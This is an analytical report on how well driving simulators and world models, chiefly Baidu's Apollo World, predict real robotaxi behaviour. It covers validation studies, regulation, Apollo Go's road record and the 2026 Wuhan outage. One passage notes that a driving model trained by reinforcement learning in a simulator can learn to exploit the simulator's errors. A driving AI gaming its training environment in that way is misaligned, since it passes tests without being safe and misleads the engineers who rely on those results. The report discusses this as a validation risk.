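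It is harder to show that the car makes the same decisions in simulation as on the road, because a tiny difference can reverse a decision. Suppose a car merges only into gaps of at least four seconds. If the real gap is 4.1 seconds and the simulated one is 3.9, the real car merges and the simulated one waits, and the two then face different traffic. *HelloWorld* (2026), which describes a video generator coupled to a driving model, notes that both also move steadily away from the recorded drive, because the driving model acts on generated pictures while the generator builds on its own earlier output.

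Engineers also need to know how much two real drives would have differed, but ordinary traffic never repeats itself. *DriveE2E* (2025) cites this as a reason not to run controlled road comparisons, and adds that staging the traffic at a public junction could endanger other people. A closed track avoids that danger, but its traffic consists of dummies and hired drivers.

Crash rates are the hardest to compare, because the simulator must also reproduce how often each dangerous situation arises. Estimating a crash rate to within 30 per cent takes about 30 crashes. At the American average of one police-reported crash per 484,000 kilometres for each vehicle, that would take about 14.5 million kilometres of real driving, roughly 20 times the distance of Baidu's road test for a new version. Even then, the rates could match by coincidence if the simulator had too few reckless drivers but too many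 blurred pedestrians.

Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 107 measured sensor data or perception, 96 measured driving behaviour, and 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions. Only three studies covered all of these and the car's physical motion.

A simulated car's motion needs to be checked separately against a real car's. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares the two during manoeuvres such as a J-turn, in which a reversing car spins round to drive forwards. Peak sideways acceleration in the simulator was between 3.5 and 11 times the real value, while peak body roll was only about a tenth of it. Both are signs of danger, and the researchers could find these errors only by comparing the simulator with the real car. A robotaxi drives far more gently, but it may have to swerve or brake hard in the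 situations that Baidu most wants to test.

Planners that stay close to a recorded human path don't necessarily drive well when they control a simulated car. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared the two and found a rank correlation of −0.36, too weak to distinguish from chance. One planner, UniAD, had the smallest path error in its group but the second-worst driving score. A score from the NAVSIM benchmark was much better at predicting how well eight planners drove in simulation, with a correlation of 0.90. Both were computer tests, however, so the result shows only that one can stand in for the other, not that either predicts driving on real roads.

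### Waabi's paired tests

The best-known figure for a simulator's realism comes from Waabi, a Canadian developer of driverless trucks. Its founder, Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, reported a score of 99.7 per cent for the company's simulator, Waabi World. Waabi recreated real drives in detail, including the other vehicles, the weather and the state of the road. It used each recreation to set up the opening of a simulated drive, then let the same version of its driving software continue in a closed loop for some tens of seconds. The score depends on how far the simulated path departs from the real one:

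realism = (1 − average relative distance) × 100.

Urtasun argues that matched pairs are better evidence than matching averages. A simulator and a road might produce the same number of hard brakes, but the simulated ones could come from imaginary pedestrians in crowded streets and the real ones from scraps of tyre on a motorway. Engineers relying on the simulator would then work on the wrong fault. Comparing pairs reveals the difference because each simulated brake has to match a real one in the same place.

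The 99.7 per cent is harder to interpret, because Urtasun doesn't say what the distance is relative to. If it is relative to the length of the drive, a simulated truck covering 500 metres in 20 seconds, at 90 km/h, could be off by an average of 1.5 metres and still score 99.7 per cent. If it failed to change lanes at all, it would end up about 3.7 metres to one side, or 0.74 per cent of the 500 metres, and would still score above 99 per cent. With another definition, the same score could mean a much closer match.

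The examples are also easy. Urtasun shows five, scoring from 99.0 to 99.8 per cent, and in each the truck changes lanes or lets other vehicles merge on an ordinary drive. None involves an emergency, and Urtasun doesn't say how many pairs there were in total. The result is good evidence that Waabi World reproduces routine motorway driving, but Urtasun goes too far in calling it "irrefutable evidence".

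Waabi has also combined simulation with track testing. In its *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety*, a real truck drives on a track while a computer adds simulated traffic to its camera and lidar data. The tyres, the brakes and the delays of the onboard computer are real, so errors in simulating them can't affect the result. If the truck behaves differently in full simulation, engineers know to look first at how those parts were simulated. The added traffic behaves no more realistically than it does in full simulation.

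### Putting versions in the right order

A developer choosing between two versions of its software only needs to know which is better, and a simulator can rank them correctly even when its absolute scores are wrong. *DREAM* (2026) tested the same control policies on a real robot arm and in a simulated copy of its surroundings, with the objects in matching positions. The simulated success rates were too low, but they ranked the policies in the same order as the real ones and correlated with them at 0.98 on one task and 0.99 on the other. Road traffic is much harder to copy than a tabletop that researchers can reset exactly.

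The most relevant result for driving comes from Xiaomi, which tested six versions of its driving model in generated video and in real vehicles. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* reports that the versions ranked in the same order in both settings for two kinds of fault, dangerous lane changes and late braking, with correlations of −0.88 and −0.84. Xiaomi doesn't explain the minus signs, but they would make sense if a higher simulator score means better driving and the road results count faults.

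With only six versions, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at about 0.24 to 0.99 for the strength of the first correlation and 0.09 to 0.98 for the second. The matching order is stronger evidence, since the two orders would match by chance only once in 720 times. But if each version was better than the last, even a crude simulator might have ranked them correctly. Xiaomi also doesn't report how far the real vehicles drove. Still, the test compares a driving world model directly with real cars, and Baidu could easily repeat it.

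Other tests in generated video have no road results to compare with. Liang and colleagues let a driving agent steer through generated scenes until it reached its destination, hit something or left the road. This is a useful test of whether the video stays coherent enough to drive in, but either the agent or the video could cause a failure.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) compares NVIDIA's video generator with a simulator that rebuilds recorded drives in 3D. Four driving systems each drove 501 scenes of 20 seconds, and they ranked in the same order by total incidents in both simulators. Three of the four were the same model with four, two or one of its cameras switched on, so their order was easy to predict. NVIDIA also counted incidents only while the car was within four metres of its recorded path, where the 3D reconstruction is most reliable. The generator's main advantage is further from that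 path, where NVIDIA had nothing reliable to check it against. No real car took part in the test, though NVIDIA calls its generator "a faithful proxy of the real world" for comparing driving systems.

### Using an imperfect simulator

A simulator can also make a limited number of road tests more informative. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a statistical method called control variates. Let F be a measurement from a real drive and G the same measurement from its simulated copy. The estimate for the real average is

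average F − β · ( average G on the copied drives − average G on many more drives ),

where β reflects how closely F and G move together.

Suppose engineers want to estimate the average smallest time gap between the car and other vehicles when it merges. The average is 1.9 seconds in 100 real merges, 2.1 seconds in simulated copies of those merges, and 2.3 seconds in 10,000 further simulated merges. The simulator overstates the gap, but the higher average in the larger simulated sample suggests that the 100 real merges were tighter than usual. With β = 0.9, the estimate becomes 1.9 − 0.9 × (2.1 − 2.3) = 2.08 seconds. A constant error in the simulator cancels out because it affects both simulated averages equally.

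If there are far more simulated drives than real ones, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between F and G. The table shows how much real testing the simulated drives replace.

| Correlation | Variance remaining | Each real test is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.3 tests |
| 0.7 | 51% | 2 tests |
| 0.9 | 19% | 5.3 tests |
| 0.95 | 10% | 10 tests |

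Luo and colleagues applied the method to 138 matched drives through intersections and 75 around curves. The correlations were above 0.9, and the variance fell by up to 82.9 per cent. Engineers don't have to assume that the simulator is accurate to use the method, but the further simulated drives must have the same mix of conditions as the driving they want to know about.

The method is meant for averages, and the researchers note that rare, extreme outcomes need separate testing. If none of the 213 pairs contains a crash, nobody can calculate how well simulated crashes correlate with real ones. A high correlation for time gaps in ordinary driving can't substitute for that, because the simulator may be inaccurate precisely when drivers panic.

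### What Baidu has reported

Baidu has published no statistical score for the realism of Apollo World's images, and no comparison of perception errors, driving paths, or fault or crash rates between the simulation and real roads. Its demonstrations show that the simulated world looks plausible and responds to the car, but they don't show that AI Driver behaves there as it does on the road.

Baidu has enough road data to test this more thoroughly. At 30 km/h, the 700,000-kilometre road test of a single version contains 5.6 million 15-second scenes. If Baidu rebuilt one in a thousand of them in simulation and had the same version drive each copy, it would have 5,600 pairs of real and simulated drives, about 26 times as many as Luo and colleagues used. It could also check whether Apollo World ranks past versions in the same order as their road tests did.

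Even after publication, people could disagree about what counts as a good result. *世界模型变天了* points out that the industry has no common public standard for this kind of validation and no agreed pass mark for physical accuracy.

### Shared blind spots

Matched tests can check only situations that someone has recorded. If Apollo World and AI Driver learn from the same fleet's recordings, AI Driver may not have learned to handle an event missing from those recordings, and Apollo World may not generate it as a test. Baidu hasn't said where its training frames came from, but its own fleet is the obvious source.

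Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of road event, and 100 of them are missing from the recordings. The driver mishandles 40 of the missing kinds and 9 of the other 900, or 49 in all. The simulator can't generate 90 of the missing kinds and 90 of the others, or 18 per cent of the total. If the driver's failures and the simulator's were unrelated, the test would miss 18 per cent of the driver's 49 weaknesses, or about 9. But both are concentrated in the missing kinds, so the test misses 36 of the 40 weaknesses there and about one of the other 9, which is three quarters of the driver's weaknesses.

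How a developer selects recordings can cause the same problem. An event that happens once in 10 million kilometres has probably occurred about 35 times in Apollo Go's 350 million kilometres. But a search for hard braking will miss the cases most useful to both models, in which the car never detected the danger and so didn't brake.

Training a driving model in the simulator increases the overlap, and the model can also learn to exploit the simulator's errors. Xiaomi trained a driving model by reinforcement learning in its world model and reports a collision rate of 0.4 per cent in 1,000 test scenes, compared with 1.2 per cent for the better of two models without this training. Xiaomi took the test scenes from a separate set of recordings, which guards against the model memorising streets. But any danger that the world model never produces was missing from both the training and the test.

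One reply is that a world model can recombine what it has learned. If it has learned about mattresses, bridges and fog, it can simulate a mattress on a bridge in fog without having been trained on a recording of one. This is a good answer for many rare events, because most of them consist of familiar things in a new arrangement.

Developers can also draw on sources outside the fleet. Waymo started from a model that had learned from general video. Xiaomi used conventional simulators to add collisions and cars leaving the road, because ordinary recordings contain too few of them. It also used a video generator to create versions of 10,000 real driving clips with different weather, hazards and reactions, after checking the generator's instructions for mistakes such as impossible braking distances. These additions make the world model less dependent on the fleet, but they also bring in any errors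 from the simulators.

Recombination works less well for new interactions than for new arrangements of familiar objects. Gasgoo lists traffic cones sliding into the lane among the events that nobody can schedule on a real road. A model that has learned only from stationary cones can put one anywhere, but it has no example of how a cone moves in a strong wind or how drivers react to a moving one. *端到端之后，AI 智驾进入“造世界”阶段* similarly notes that stable video from XPeng's generator doesn't prove that the physics is accurate, and that extreme weather, diversions around roadworks and irrational driving all require a lot of real data for calibration.

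Someone also has to choose which combinations to test. Fifty elements make 19,600 groups of three, and most are harmless. An automatic search can look for the dangerous ones, but it relies on the simulator's results to identify them. Recombining elements also doesn't show how often an event occurs, which engineers need to know to calculate a crash rate.

A second reply is that driving on real roads eventually exposes whatever the simulator missed. Baidu relies on this when it collects incidents, rebuilds them and updates the software. The argument is strong for a large fleet. A fleet that drives 30 million kilometres has a 95 per cent chance of meeting an event that occurs on average once every 10 million kilometres. Engineers can then add the event to both the simulator and the driving software's training.

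However, the correction comes late. A 700,000-kilometre road test has only about a 7 per cent chance of including such an event, so it will probably first occur with a passenger in the car. An event that happens once in a billion kilometres may not occur for years. The car must also record the event, and somebody must recognise it as a failure. Road data therefore reduces shared blind spots over time, but a developer can't count future corrections as evidence that today's version is safe.

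More independent tests would help sooner. Engineers could keep recent incidents out of the training of both models, then check how many Apollo World generates unprompted. They could also use cases from crash databases, other companies and people who did not help build the software. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend keeping evaluation data separate from data used to train or calibrate either the driver or the simulator. They also warn that updating the simulator can make earlier comparisons with the road out of date.

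### What regulators ask of simulated evidence

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted its first global regulations for fully driverless vehicles. They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The regulations have two parallel texts because countries belong to different treaties. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists one as UN Regulation 185, under which authorities approve vehicle types. The other is a global technical regulation, which countries such as China and the United States carry over into their own rules.

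Simulated kilometres are not sufficient on their own under either text. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the technical regulation requires virtual, track and real-world tests and a safety case, which is a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough. Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles after launch. UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. A proposal of 10 June, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document each simulator's scope and identify its limitations.

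Credibility here means more than a good match with a few real drives. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, set out five properties to assess:

- capability, or what the simulator can do and what risks come with relying on it
- accuracy, or how well it reproduces real data
- correctness, or how sound its data and algorithms are
- usability, or what training and experience its users need
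- fitness for purpose, or how well it suits the particular vehicle and the conditions in which it will drive

The EU amended these rules in 2026 through Implementing Regulation 2026/481. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, distinguishes "operational" functions, such as small steering corrections, from "tactical" ones, such as deciding whether to overtake. A simulator might be fit for testing only one kind, because steering corrections depend on the tyres and decisions to overtake depend on other drivers.

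Regulators can also run their own checks, called confirmatory tests. In April 2026 the European Commission explained that these may be virtual if they fall within what the simulator can handle, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The assessor chooses the scenarios, which makes the tests somewhat more independent than a company's own. But if the assessor runs them in the manufacturer's simulator, they will still miss anything that simulator fails to model.

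Much of the detail is still unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes draft guidance on how to apply the rules, which the UN working group was due to consider in September 2026. At a workshop in May, most participants wanted to model virtual testing of other vehicle technology on the driverless-vehicle text. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing*, they still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility, which determine how closely a simulator must match the road.

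China helped to draft the global regulation and is preparing a mandatory national standard based on it. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the standard will add more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that in late June the draft was complete and going through approval. The standard includes standardised test scenarios and combines the same kinds of test as the global regulation. Until it takes effect, driverless services in China depend on pilot programmes and local permits. Most of Apollo Go's cities are in China, so the final standard will largely determine how much road testing Baidu could replace with results from Apollo World.

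## Apollo Go's record on real roads

Baidu can check Apollo World against real driving by Apollo Go's cars, and errors in the model could harm their passengers. At the launch, Baidu said Apollo Go had operated in 28 cities, provided more than 23 million rides and driven more than 350 million kilometres autonomously, including more than 240 million with nobody at the wheel.

The city and distance figures were already a little old. Baidu had published them with its second-quarter results, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, reports newer totals from 16 November of 30 cities by October and more than 390 million autonomous kilometres by the end of that month. The 30 cities must include places where Apollo Go only tests its cars, since FintecDaily puts the number of mainland cities at about 20 and Apollo Go has few commercial services outside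 mainland China.

A year earlier, Baidu (2025) had reported that Apollo Go covered 22 cities and had driven 240 million kilometres, 140 million of them driverless. The total then rose to 350 million, and about 100 million of the 110 million new kilometres, or roughly nine in ten, had no safety operator.

The fleet drove about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter of 2026, or 370,000 a day, which is nearly four times the most that Apollo World can simulate.

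China Daily reported that Apollo Go gave 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025 and had a running total above 17 million. If the newer total of 23 million dates from mid-2026, like the distances published with it, the service has since added only about 2.4 million rides a quarter. The most likely reason for the slowdown is that service in Wuhan, its largest driverless area, closed in April.

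### Commercial services and tests

| Market | Stage | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | Commercial | Driverless operation, with Wuhan only partly reopened as of September |
| Dubai | Commercial | Driverless, with a wider area and twice as many cars in the third quarter |
| Abu Dhabi | Commercial permits | Driverless permits granted by late 2025 |
| Hong Kong | Test | Nobody at the wheel on Airport Island since 27 July 2026 |
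| London | Test | On public roads since late July 2026, with a public service planned for 2027 |
| Switzerland | Test | On public roads since June 2026 with PostBus, the public bus operator |
| South Korea | Testing or expansion | No start date given |

Abu Dhabi is the hardest market to classify, because Lucia lists it among those where testing or expansion is under way, although Baidu had announced the commercial permits a year earlier. In London, Apollo Go works with the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft, in Lyft's case through its European subsidiary Freenow (TechNode, *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time*, 2026).

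Hong Kong has allowed Apollo Go onto its roads in stages. Apollo Go received the city's first pilot licence in November 2024 and began testing on Airport Island, then expanded to Tung Chung, Kowloon East and the south of Hong Kong Island. In February 2026, the Transport Department allowed operators in a control centre to join those on board in monitoring the cars. Apollo Go received a permit to drive with no one at the wheel in July. Baidu told Global Times that no company had done this before on public roads where traffic keeps to the left (*World’s first fully driverless road test*, 2026).

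Where traffic keeps to the left, the turn across oncoming traffic is the right turn, roundabouts run clockwise, and a pedestrian stepping off the kerb meets the nearest cars coming from the right. Passengers board from the left, so the car has to watch for cyclists on that side. If engineers mirrored recordings from the mainland, the road signs would read backwards and some of the traffic would break the law. Mainland drivers may usually turn right on a red light. In the mirror image they would turn left on red, which Hong Kong and Britain forbid unless a separate signal allows it.

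### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go cars stalled in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026). A traffic police officer said in a video that at least 100 cars had stopped, according to a Reuters story carried by The Express Tribune, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that some cars stood in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides.

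Passengers could open the doors from inside, but some were afraid to step into the traffic and called the police. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang (2026) interviewed Lu Guanggu, who had been stuck in a car on an elevated part of the Third Ring Road. Lu's trip should have taken 20 minutes but took nearly two hours. Nobody answered Lu's calls to customer service, and after half an hour the car played a recorded message attributing the problem to a "network issue".

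Another passenger reached an agent within seconds through the SOS button and walked away, FintecDaily reports. Someone else pressed the button repeatedly, but the system hung up each time, and they needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Police said nobody was hurt, though videos showed other vehicles rear-ending stationary robotaxis.

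The police blamed a "system failure" and left the details to an investigation. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's back-end computers than suffered a fault in the driving software. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published 100 days later, states this as the cause and adds that the lost connection triggered a "minimum risk strategy", a fallback that stops the car where it is. Lu's experience fits that explanation. The car pulled off the main carriageway once the SOS system responded, so it could evidently still drive. As of early September, Baidu had not published the cause or its repairs.

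Stopping on the spot carries little risk in a quiet side street, but on a fast road it endangers the people behind. A driver at 80 km/h needs about 53 metres to stop on a dry surface, assuming a reaction time of 0.75 seconds. If that driver is two seconds behind another car, and the other car swerves around a stationary robotaxi at the last moment, the driver has only about 44 metres in which to stop.

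### The licence halt and the return to Wuhan

On 29 April, Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new Level 4 licences. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the industry ministry and two other agencies had met officials from cities with robotaxis and told them to carry out their own safety reviews. Companies could not add cars to their fleets, begin new tests or enter new cities, according to the version of the report in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Existing services elsewhere continued. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and the ministries didn't respond to its questions, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*.

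Later events support Bloomberg's account. On 21 July, the Chinese developer Momenta announced that it had received approval for road tests in Shenzhen, which had just revised its rules (Gasgoo, *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License*, 2026). Tessier (2026) writes in *Robotaxis en Chine* that the approval followed a freeze linked to the Baidu incident. On 23 July, San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that robotaxi authorisations were in force again across the country. The halt had lasted about three months.

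Apollo Go returned to Wuhan at the start of August, in three outlying districts that avoided the crowded centre. FintecDaily found that users in the Economic Development Zone could complete trips, while in Caidian the app accepted orders but users waited a long time without getting a car.

The outage may also affect the rules for every Chinese operator. According to 数智研究社, China's draft mandatory safety standard requires a car to choose a reasonable course of action with its own computers when communication is unstable or remote help fails. A test of this requirement would have to check where the car stops as well as whether it stops.

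### Other incidents and the missing crash rate

In August 2025, an Apollo Go car with a passenger aboard fell into a construction pit in Chongqing. Reuters reported that nobody was injured. The AI Incident Database's page on Baidu lists the Wuhan outage and an alleged collision between a robotaxi and a pedestrian. The database has one report of the alleged collision.

These cases can't show how safe the service is, because publicised incidents don't give a reliable count of all incidents. News coverage nearly always includes unusual events, such as a car ending up in a pit, but rarely minor collisions. Baidu called its safety record "outstanding" in its 2025 results, and 杨's account of the latest results includes similar praise, but neither gives a crash rate.

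Apollo Go has driven far enough to produce a useful injury-crash rate. American vehicles average one injury crash each per 1.72 million kilometres. At that rate, Apollo Go would have had about 140 such crashes in its 240 million driverless kilometres. If it had half that many, its rate could be estimated to within about a quarter at 95 per cent confidence. Fatal crashes are rarer. Even if Apollo Go had none, that would show only that its rate was below one per 80 million kilometres, which is not quite enough to show that it matches the American average of one per 95 million. For a fair comparison, Baidu would also need the crash rate of human drivers in the same districts. Apollo Go's rate would mostly reflect the older layered software, but Baidu could still check whether that software crashes as often in Apollo World as on real roads.

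### Which failures a traffic simulator could catch

A simulator of roads and road users can reveal when a car misjudges a gap or fails to detect an obstacle. The pit in Chongqing is this kind of problem, but it would be a demanding test. If a lidar sensor sits 1.9 metres above the road and the near edge of a three-metre-long pit is 20 metres ahead, a pulse that just clears that edge drops only another 29 centimetres before it hits the far wall. From that distance, the pit looks like a shallow step. A world model trained mostly on intact roads might generate asphalt in place of the pit, and the car would pass the test. Engineers would need recordings of real pits, or a track test, to check the model's output.

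The outage in Wuhan combined several failures that call for different tests.

| Failure | Could a traffic simulator catch it? | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Car drives into a construction pit | Yes, if it generates open pits correctly | Track test with a real excavation |
| Car hits a pedestrian | Often, depending on the cause | Track test with a dummy |
| Fleet loses contact with the back end | No | Switching off servers and network links on purpose |
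| Car responds by stopping in a live lane | Yes, if engineers cut the car's simulated connection | Supervised test on a closed road |
| Other drivers run into the stationary car | Partly, if simulated drivers can be inattentive | Crash records from real breakdowns |
| Passengers can't reach help | No | Emergency drills and overload tests of the phone system |

Apollo World could therefore have shown Baidu in advance what a disconnected car would do on a ring road, but not how likely the disconnection was. Traffic does not affect whether a server fails, so simulating more driving would not produce the fault.

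The danger of a shared fault is also hard to see in safety figures for single cars. Suppose a city has 500 robotaxis, and each has a 1 per cent chance of stalling on a given evening, independently of the others. About five will stall, and the chance that 100 will stall together is negligible. If all 500 also depend on a server that fails one evening in a thousand, the average rises only from 5 to about 5.5 stalled cars an evening, but every car stops on the evening the server fails. Ten support workers who need ten minutes for each car can deal with the usual five at once, but the last of 100 stranded passengers would wait 100 minutes, and the last of 500 more than eight hours.

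Baidu could simulate part of this problem in its virtual city. AI Driver accepts virtual orders there, and if those orders pass through a copy of Apollo Go's real dispatch system, engineers could disconnect a hundred virtual cars at once and watch the queues form behind them. Baidu hasn't said whether AI Driver is connected to such a copy. Waymo had a comparable problem in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights and stalled its robotaxis across the city. Engineers can easily switch off every traffic light in a simulated district, but they have to think of testing that first.

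### The cost of a new city

Baidu's commercial argument for simulation is that road testing is too expensive and slow to repeat in every city. Frank McCleary of the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, quoted in a news-agency report republished as *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*, said that every company in the field faces capital costs for vehicles and for training models, and that the speed of a launch "comes down to your technology's ability to adapt" to the new environment. The report notes that Chinese robotaxi companies often leave much of the cost of owning and running cars abroad to local partners. The robotaxi companies still bear the cost of developing the technology.

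Baidu hasn't published what it spends on a new city, but some of the cost can be roughly estimated. If a city needed the full 700,000-kilometre road test, the driving would take about 23,000 hours. Safety operators' wages would come to about £470,000, assuming £20 an hour in London. A company of Baidu's size can easily afford that, but the delay may cost more. The test would occupy 100 cars for 47 days. At 20 rides a day per car, the peak average FintecDaily gives for Wuhan, those cars could have made 94,000 passenger trips in that time.

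Regulators can delay a driverless service far more than the test driving does. *Hong Kong ramps up autonomous vehicle tests* (Lam, 2026) reports that Hong Kong had issued seven pilot licences covering 63 vehicles by June 2026. Those vehicles could drive 700,000 kilometres in about 74 days, but Apollo Go took 20 months to get from its first licence to its first test with nobody at the wheel. Better simulation would shorten such a wait only if the regulator accepted simulation results in place of some of the trials. In Wuhan, Apollo Go lost four months of business in its largest driverless area because of an outage that probably began outside the driving software.
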